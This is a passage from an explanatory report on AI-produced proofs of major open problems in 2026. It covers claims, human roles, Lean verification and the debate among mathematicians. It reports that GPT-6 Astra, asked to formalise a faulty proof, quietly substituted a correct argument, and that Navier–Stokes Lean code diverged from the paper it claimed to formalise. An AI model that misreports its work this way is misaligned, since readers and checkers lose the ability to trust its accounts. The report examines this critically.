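The output is the same, and a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also produces it. No inverse can send one output back to three inputs, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. A reader who can differentiate polynomials can check the whole result, so it did not need a panel of experts as the unit-distance proof did.

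A calculation like this does not show why the counterexample works or how anyone could have found it. Human mathematicians explained much of this within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with finding an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with giving, on 23 July, a geometric explanation in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao extended this idea and found new counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps in which a typical output comes from as many inputs as one likes. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives a simpler way to find one. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

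*When machines do math*, in The Indian Express, reports that Alpöge credited the discovery to work with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model. That credit does not establish who had the decisive idea, so although the counterexample itself is secure, it is uncertain whether the model found it autonomously.

### OpenAI's ten results and Anthropic's work in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The results cover a much wider range of mathematics than the Erdős problems. The table paraphrases the list in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

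| Question | Reported result |
|---|---|
| How densely can equal balls fill high-dimensional space? | lower ceilings on the density |
| How many code words can there be if every two differ in at least a set number of places? | exponentially better bounds |
| Can finite permutations approximate every infinite group (in the sense called sofic)? | no |
| Do the von Neumann algebras of certain groups determine the groups (Connes's rigidity conjecture)? | no |
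| How many arithmetic steps does it take to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant? | new minimum numbers of steps |
| Does repeating a two-player quantum game make it exponentially harder to win every round? | yes |
| How hard is it to find a lattice point near a given point? | hard even to approximate within a polynomial factor |
| How large can a convex body be if its centre of mass is its only interior lattice point? | the maximum in every dimension |
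| How many points can avoid a triangle in a single colour? | more than exponentially many as colours increase |
| Do two conjectures about networks without certain patterns hold? | answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The question about triangles is related to the colouring problem that Gowers uses as an example. If every pair of six points is joined by a line in one of two colours, some three of the points must be joined by lines of the same colour. With three colours, 17 points are needed to guarantee this. The new result shows that, as the number of colours k grows, the number of points needed eventually exceeds any fixed number raised to the power k.

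Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, had earlier proved a weaker version of Astra's claimed result on repeated games. In these games, two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions, and they may share entangled particles. Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds rises, but he could prove only a fairly slow fall. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls that GPT-5.5 had made little progress on proving an exponential fall only a month before. He presumed that Astra's proof was correct but had not checked it when he wrote.

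OpenAI's staff chose the problems and prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model generated the mathematical arguments and then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the writing and formalisation. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried.

An unreleased version of Claude also produced a new result that month, after Anthropic employees asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It did not prove the hypothesis but improved a decades-old bound related to it. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, the work took a day and a half and used about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. The instruction was unusually loose, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thought the work showed that AI could do interesting research,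 not only solve specific problems people gave it.

On 23 August Alpöge announced another result he had obtained with Claude, about the six-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians can label the points on an ordinary sphere with complex numbers so that the labels on neighbouring patches fit together smoothly. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which higher-dimensional spheres allow a similar labelling, called a complex structure. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled out every higher dimension except six. In a paper of nearly 100 pages, Alpöge and Claude claim that the six-dimensional sphere does have a complex structure, contrary to an influential 1996 paper.

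In September, Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, that experts were leaning towards accepting the result. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had streamlined the argument and done enough of the calculations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had formally proved a version of the statement, though mathematicians still had to work out how his proof related to Alpöge's paper.

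### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down because some quantity becomes infinite. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of them.

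The official statement of the problem, by Charles Fefferman, lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them would answer the prize question:

- A: without an outside force, a smooth flow in unbounded space stays smooth forever.
- B: the same holds in space that repeats periodically.
- C: with a suitable smooth outside force, a smooth flow in unbounded space can break down.
- D: the same breakdown can occur in periodic space.

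On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which say that smooth solutions can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a formalisation in Lean. The result does not settle whether solutions always stay smooth when no external force acts on the fluid.

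About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The work took 88 hours and millions of dollars of computing. Humans had already developed much of the surrounding theory. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker singles out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa as sources of key ideas.

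Another team was close to the same result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, can break down under a smooth outside force. Forkast reports that they released papers on this and several other fluid equations on 7 September, after a year of work with Claude and OpenAI's Codex and Astra. Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their approach to Navier–Stokes. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that rumours about this work prompted OpenAI's effort, though OpenAI denies that its model drew on Buckmaster's unpublished ideas. Even if the agents found every step themselves, humans had already brought the problem within reach.

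By early November, the proof's status depended mainly on the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had found that the code did not match the written proof, but Hansen believed the code contained a solution.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts at once, sorted into 372 groups, and presented them as solutions to 372 problems. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that they range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. The same unreleased model that had worked on Navier–Stokes produced them in weeks. On average, a solution took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

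Humans played a small part in each solution. OpenAI's staff posed the problems to the model and decided how to release the answers, with advice from an independent group of mathematicians. But readers have little evidence for judging how autonomously the model solved each problem, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them.

OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five Millennium problems that were then unsolved, but no full solution to any of them. The advance related to the Riemann hypothesis drew the most attention. According to Hindustan Times, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had done it would receive "an instant Fields Medal". In the same release, OpenAI claimed to prove the maximal form of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, a result close to the work for which Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal in July.

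Lean code accompanied 127 of the 372 solutions. Specialists have to check the other 245 by reading them, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that some of the solutions OpenAI released had already been retracted for mistakes by late November. OpenAI claims to have solved 372 problems, but the number of correct and new solutions could be lower.

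### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, each important enough to have made a mathematician's career. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. In the plane such a set can have zero area, but the conjecture says that in n-dimensional space it must still have dimension n. Mathematicians had proved this for up to three dimensions. OpenAI claimed a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a stronger statement about how waves spread, and The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's claim that this settles Kakeya in all dimensions. OpenAI released the model's output, and experts were still studying it in early November.

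The second claim is about the limits of computation. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Better algorithms reduce the 2 to about 1.3. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce it below some fixed number greater than 1. OpenAI's model produced a proof that the hypothesis is false, which would mean that algorithms can bring the number arbitrarily close to 1.

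Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to show that certain tasks cannot be done quickly. If the disproof is correct, those papers no longer establish such limits, though the tasks may still be slow in practice. One affected paper would be a follow-up to the unit-distance result, on finding the two points of a set that are furthest apart. It assumes a stronger form of the hypothesis, which would also be false. OpenAI said it had verified the disproof in Lean and was publishing both the written proof and the code.

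The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for the forces inside the atom. This Millennium problem has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory exists by constructing it in four dimensions without approximations or contradictions. The second is to prove the mass gap, meaning that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. Its model had produced a written proof by 9 September, and the Lean version was finished on 16 October, according to a statement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

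OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private and gave it to a committee of five outside physicists. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the model had proved existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean code addressed the right problem, and that they published its roughly one million lines. They did not claim to understand the written proof fully. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

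### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate for the primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on, extended to complex values of s. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

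The generalised hypothesis is the same claim for a family of related functions. Mathematicians use the relevant ones here, Dirichlet L-functions, to study primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved both the original Riemann hypothesis and the generalised one for Dirichlet L-functions. He released a Lean library of about 17 million lines and a four-page note, but no full human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the division of work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses derivatives. An expression such as x² has the derivative 2x, but a whole number such as 9 has no useful derivative of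 that kind.

Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions with one type of symmetry over to another. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, a step that International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also attributes to it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he had not yet mastered some of the mathematics it used. Unlike the unit-distance proof, this was a collaboration in which a specialist chose the problem and steered the work towards a promising approach over several weeks, while the system supplied crucial steps.

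Verification was fast. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library). They confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis exactly and ran the proof through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's separate check also covered the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider conjectures about other L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). By 29 November one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct, according to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026).

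Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a proof attempt on the same day as Alpöge. He had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI, and it still had gaps. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former doctoral adviser considered the draft credible.

The Clay Institute considers a solution for the prize only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. In early December the institute had not decided how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on Claude. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

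### Claims, human roles and status

The last column gives the latest known status of each claim.

| Date | Claim | System | Human part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ten Erdős problems solved | GPT-5 | OpenAI staff mistook literature finds for new solutions | retracted; published solutions already existed |
| January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Barreto and Price chose it and wrote the prompts | formal check complete; no earlier proof known |
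| May 2026 | Erdős problem 1196 | ChatGPT | Price prompted; specialists checked and co-wrote the paper | paper by specialists and Price |
| 20 May | unit-distance conjecture false | unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI posed the problem; nine mathematicians checked the proof | confirmed; true exponent still unknown |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture false in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 | Alpöge worked with it; source of the main idea unclear | confirmed by calculation; two dimensions open in November |
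| 1 August | ten results in several fields | internal version of Astra | OpenAI chose the problems and helped write the papers | Lean proofs by the same model |
| 23 August | six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | Claude | Alpöge worked with it; Engel clarified the argument | experts leaning towards acceptance in September |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, alternatives C and D | about 10,000 OpenAI agents | OpenAI directed them; earlier human work supplied key ideas | Lean proof; does not match the written one |
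| 6 October | 372 problems in 722 manuscripts | unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems | 127 have Lean code; reports of some retractions |
| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions | OpenAI model | OpenAI enlisted outside experts | under study in early November |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis false | OpenAI model | OpenAI enlisted outside experts | OpenAI reports a Lean check; under study in early November |
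| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI model | Balaban's earlier programme; five physicists assessed the claim | committee satisfied on 10 November; mass gap open |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions | internal version of Claude | Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work | Lean checks passed; prize undecided in early December |

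## Whether the AI proofs are correct and whether they add understanding

Nine mathematicians checked the unit-distance proof, and anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Many of the claims since September 2026 are much harder to check, because the written proof is hundreds of pages long or missing. People who accept these results mostly do so because they passed a check in Lean, so it matters what that check guarantees. Mathematicians disagree about how much a correct proof is worth if nobody can follow it.

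### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Lean depends on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming that The Indian Express describes. A statement corresponds to a type, which in programming is a category such as "whole number" or "list of words". A proof corresponds to a program that produces something of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the program produces something of the type its author declared.

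A formal proof contains the definitions that the theorem depends on, then the statement, then the proof. A small core of the software, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. Lean also lets users mark a gap with "sorry" or add an axiom, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof needs to confirm that it contains neither. Assumptions can save a lot of work, which is why one Lean version of the unit-distance proof has about 15,000 lines and another has 1.2 million. Epoch AI explains that the longer version had to derive from first principles a deep result that the written proof could cite.

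A successful check means that the statement, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms and from anything else the author assumed. The statement may still be the wrong one. Take the false claim that ε² is greater than ε whenever ε lies strictly between 0 and 1. (If ε is 1/2, its square is only 1/4.) Suppose that whoever translates the claim into Lean declares ε to be a whole number when it should be a real number. Lean will then accept this proof:

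1. Assume that ε is greater than 0 and less than 1.
2. A whole number greater than 0 is at least 1, so ε is at least 1.
3. This contradicts the assumption that ε is less than 1.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that ε² is greater than ε.

Lean is right to accept the statement, but it is true only because its hypothesis is impossible, since no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1. The mistake is easy to see here, but in a long formalisation it could be hidden in the definitions. For example, a theorem might cover every flow with four properties when no flow has all four. A claim that something exists can go wrong in the opposite way, when a definition is so loose that a trivial object satisfies it.

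One safeguard against impossible hypotheses is to produce an example that satisfies them. Anyone who tried this with ε would offer 1/2, which Lean would reject because it is not a whole number. Using a statement that other people wrote before the proof existed is safer still. The check on the Riemann hypothesis was strong because the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the version already in Lean's main library.

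Many new results have no such version to match. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told a Stanford meeting in spring 2026 that much of mathematics is missing from the formal libraries, and he was concerned about AI systems writing incorrect definitions. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) also quotes Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, on the need for people to check that statements and definitions capture a paper's intended meaning. These checks matter particularly for the ten August results because OpenAI used the same model to find the arguments and write the Lean code.

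The kernel could also contain a bug that lets through an invalid step. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, raised this possibility in The Indian Express. Running a proof through several independent checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, makes it much less likely that such a bug will cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

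Until recently, formalisation was too slow to help with most new results. Thomas Hales turned to it after referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. The formal version took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a simplified version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. The people who formalised Hales's proof had worked through it themselves, but an AI system can now produce both a proof and its Lean version without anyone reading either.

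### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper with Lean code, and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes two places where the code does not follow the paper's argument.

The researchers started with a simpler case, the fact that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put the argument into Lean. That factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was sound.

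One of the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an estimate for functions on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. The estimate limits how large the first m derivatives of the output can be. In the paper, it requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Both arguments add up a series with one term for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/|k|⁴ with five. Any power above 2 gives a finite sum in two dimensions, so the paper's stronger estimate looks right, although Lean has not verified it.

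The other mismatch is larger and concerns a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean bound contains an extra quantity, a measure of how sharply the difference between the two solutions varies, and rearranging it is not enough to recover the paper's bound. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about a family of operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them and needs an extra derivative to compensate.

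Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way AI systems produce formal proofs. A system drafts Lean code using the written proof as a guide, then revises the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure rewards staying close to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system has to find a different one to succeed.

They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. But this general result does not rule out carefully comparing one paper with its code. The researchers did so with GPT-6 Astra's help, and they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. The time and care this takes are probably a more serious obstacle in practice.

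The study does not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a real solution, so the theorem is probably correct, and the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That is plausible, since in another of the researchers' small examples the model replaced a correct proof with a different correct proof. But it would mean that one of the two Navier–Stokes proofs has not been formally checked.

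### What people have checked, withdrawn and withheld

Most of the October release has not had even this kind of check. Lean code accompanied 127 of the 372 solutions, or 34%. The Indian Express reports a higher share from OpenAI's repository in mid-October, 300 of 719 main results, or 42%. The higher figure is based on individual manuscripts, and the lower one on groups of related manuscripts.

The repository listed 719 manuscripts because OpenAI had withdrawn three of the original 722 on 7 October, a day after releasing them. One contained a sign error. It invalidated an argument and a construction that two other papers relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. When papers in a large release build on one another, a mistake can spread quickly. Lean is good at catching such slips, but the wrong factorisation shows that an AI system can also fix an error while translating a proof into Lean and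 leave it uncorrected in the paper.

Outside mathematicians could not check OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof for errors while OpenAI withheld it. The committee of physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that this secrecy made needless errors more likely. Buzzard told them that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. A reasonable argument for some delay is that many people would have spent time on a faulty proof. But the committee's approval on 10 November rested mainly on the Lean code, so it does not show whether the written proof is correct.

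| Claim | Written proof | Lean code | What people have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 18 pages | 1.2 million lines | nine mathematicians checked the written proof |
| Navier–Stokes | 166 pages | public | Hansen's team found mismatches but believes the code contains a solution |
| Yang–Mills existence | 1,147 pages | about 1 million lines | five physicists checked that the code addresses the right problem |
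| Riemann hypothesis | four-page note | about 17 million lines, since compressed to about 76,000 | the Lean community matched the statement to its library and ran several checkers |

In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the mathematician David Manderscheid says the Riemann proof is roughly 250,000 pages long and expects mathematicians to take a while to be satisfied that it is correct. His figure probably describes the code printed out, since 17 million lines would fill 250,000 pages at 68 lines a page. At the same rate, the compressed version would fill about 1,100 pages. Lean can check a proof of this length, and the checks of 21 November are already good evidence that the hypothesis is true, though they do not help anyone see why it is true.

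### The problems that AI systems did not solve

OpenAI's August release shows how much undisclosed failures can matter. OpenAI gave a total computing cost for the ten solutions, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without getting a result. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if the model had tried 20 problems, but only 1% if it had tried 1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the real cost per solution would be twice the published figure in the first case and 100 times in the second.

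The October release is better in this respect because OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems. If only the 127 solutions with Lean code are correct, the success rate is about 3% rather than 9%.

Even an exact overall success rate would not show which kinds of problems the model can solve or how it fails. Suppose 1,200 of the 4,000 problems were obscure and 2,800 were well known. The model could have solved 360 of the obscure ones (30%) and 12 of the well-known ones (0.4%), and the total would still be 372. A list of the failures would show whether the real results were this lopsided. It would also show how often the model reported that it had no proof and how often it produced a wrong one, which someone would need to know to decide how far to trust its next proof.

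A low success rate can still be useful to mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers imagines giving an AI system 1,000 problems and having it solve 1% of them. That would make ten good papers a year, which he considers a fantastic career for a mathematician. A low rate matters more to someone who wants to know whether the system will solve one particular problem.

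### The dispute over unpublished work

Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem only after it heard about his research with Alpöge, and of copying their unusual method, which had taken them months to work out. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, OpenAI denied having seen any of their work. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge, who works for its competitor Anthropic.

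Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools as well as Claude, so some of their unpublished work presumably passed through OpenAI's systems. Sundararajan mentions allegations of plagiarism from chats that users had considered private. These points explain why people are suspicious, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's staff or its model used the material. Similarities between the two teams' approaches are weak evidence, because both teams could draw on the earlier published ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's instructions to its agents and the agents' working records would be much better evidence than the finished proof.

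The dispute affects what the proof shows about AI, but not whether the theorem is true. If OpenAI's staff knew only that others were close to a solution, they had a good reason to try the problem, but the agents still had to find the argument. If the agents received the approach itself, the main idea came from humans and the result was not autonomous.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether an AI system can deserve credit. The Leiden Declaration, which came out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center (Universiteit Leiden, 2026), was published in June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It reserves authorship for people on the grounds that every result depends on collective human labour. Silicon Reckoner, in *Mathematics is not rational really*, reports that Gowers and Hales reject this. Gowers imagines a system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and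 formalises its own solutions. He argues that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for.

### The case that solving problems is only a means

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a joint letter, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, and that the race to solve them is harming the subject.

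The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories call problem-solving "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and an AI system can produce a solution without anyone gaining that understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. A company that uses famous problems to measure its models has little reason to wait until mathematicians understand the proof. The signatories add that rushed announcements leave no time to write up a proof properly, isolate its new ideas or cite the earlier work it used. The Navier–Stokes paper was an obvious case. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians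 are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, its 166 pages contain little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide.

Tao developed the argument in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not their destination. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution, and that people who get the answer too soon may miss both. He said that continuing to optimise blindly for solving problems, and nothing else, had become "actively harmful" to the subject's future. Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* reports that he made the same argument at Harvard. He suggested that people leave heavy calculation to AI and concentrate on new questions, intuitive explanations and coordinating the tools.

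Tao had long encouraged mathematicians to use AI, but he had also raised his concern about understanding before. In March he argued that slow human proofs have valuable side effects, since researchers gain expertise and record instructive dead ends. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he compared AI to cars on streets built for pedestrians. He proposed new infrastructure for machine-made mathematics, including libraries of rough proofs for people to refine. At the Stanford meeting he suggested judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. By October he was doing very little mathematics and worried that companies were using the subject mainly to test their models, according to Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

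In a post explaining why he did not sign the letter, Gowers gives a good example of what people learn from a failed attempt. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The differences between the successive cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later in his education.

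Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to the suggestion that understanding is the right goal and problem-solving only a means to it. As he wrote in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, some mathematicians put solving problems first, and he counts himself among those the letter seems to criticise. The suggestion therefore describes the priorities of some mathematicians, not the purpose of the whole subject. His objection does not affect Tao's point about lost side effects, because losing them would matter to problem-solvers too.

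The letter's website listed more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the letter about understanding but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what the profession rewarded, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand changes to those rewards. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes the related argument that proofs were always a residue of the work, and that the profession had mistaken them for its product long before AI.

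The other response is by Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and so has an interest in the outcome. He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested, and that no individual can fully understand the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes thousands of pages. In his view, formally verified AI proofs would just give mathematicians more theorems of this kind. This is a strong argument that such proofs are useful. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their results now stand even if nobody understands Alpöge and Claude's proof. But different people understood different parts of the classification and could explain them to others. Nobody has yet claimed to understand the Riemann proof in that way.

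### How mathematicians have used AI results

Two results, one from May and one from July, gave mathematicians more to work on, whereas the signatories warned that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground". After the unit-distance proof appeared, mathematicians used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Kontorovich found this the most interesting thing about the AI proof, and hopes for a golden age in which people learn a great deal of mathematics this way. Within days of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, people had a geometric explanation for it.

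In both cases people had something they could understand. The unit-distance proof was 18 pages long, and two of the mathematicians who reused it, Bloom and Sawin, had already helped to check and shorten it. The Jacobian counterexample consists of three formulas. A proof that exists mainly as a million lines of code gives people much less that they can understand and build on. Manderscheid describes most of the 722 October papers as incomprehensible to a human mathematician, and thinks PhD programmes should require students to digest and explain solutions as well as find them. Two successes are too few to show that a proof's length determines whether people can build on it, and mathematicians have had only weeks to study the longest proofs.

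Human mathematicians can also leave a subject inactive by solving its problems too quickly, as Thurston did with foliations. His experience supports the medallists' view of how the harm happens, but also suggests that better explanations could prevent some of it, whether a person or a machine produces the proof. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, said on the Quanta panel that brilliant mathematicians have had ideas that were never taken up because they could not convince others of them.

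### Whether AI systems have built any theory

Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) that AI systems are very good at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building theory. Some of the AI results were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others applied a known technique that experts on the problem did not know or had not thought to use. Schneier and his co-author thought that an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to disprove the unit-distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that nobody with that expertise had a reason to try. They had not yet seen an AI system develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

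The best-documented results since then mostly fit this description. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and for Yang–Mills, its model built on Balaban's programme. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge started from Stepanov's method and found the substitute for derivatives himself. These problems were much harder than the ones Schneier and his co-author discussed. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes". Completing a research programme is a greater achievement than finding a clever counterexample, but in these cases humans had still supplied the framework.

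The record gives no clear example of AI building a theory, but it is not a good test of whether AI could, for two reasons. Companies mostly give their systems precise questions and publish the answers, so the systems have had few chances to propose a theory. And if a proof of a thousand pages contained a valuable new concept, people might not notice it until they had worked through the proof.

Vakil's reason for expecting difficulty was that current methods can improve at anything that comes with enough examples or a clear measure of success, whereas a student learns to handle situations unlike any seen before. It is easy to score a proof automatically, but much harder to score a definition whose value may take years to become clear. Steven Strogatz, one of the panel's hosts, disagreed. He expects AI systems to ask questions that people find interesting and to explain mathematics better than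 Martin Gardner, the great populariser. He thinks humans will soon lose their advantage in taste. Vakil replied that such predictions need some evidence.

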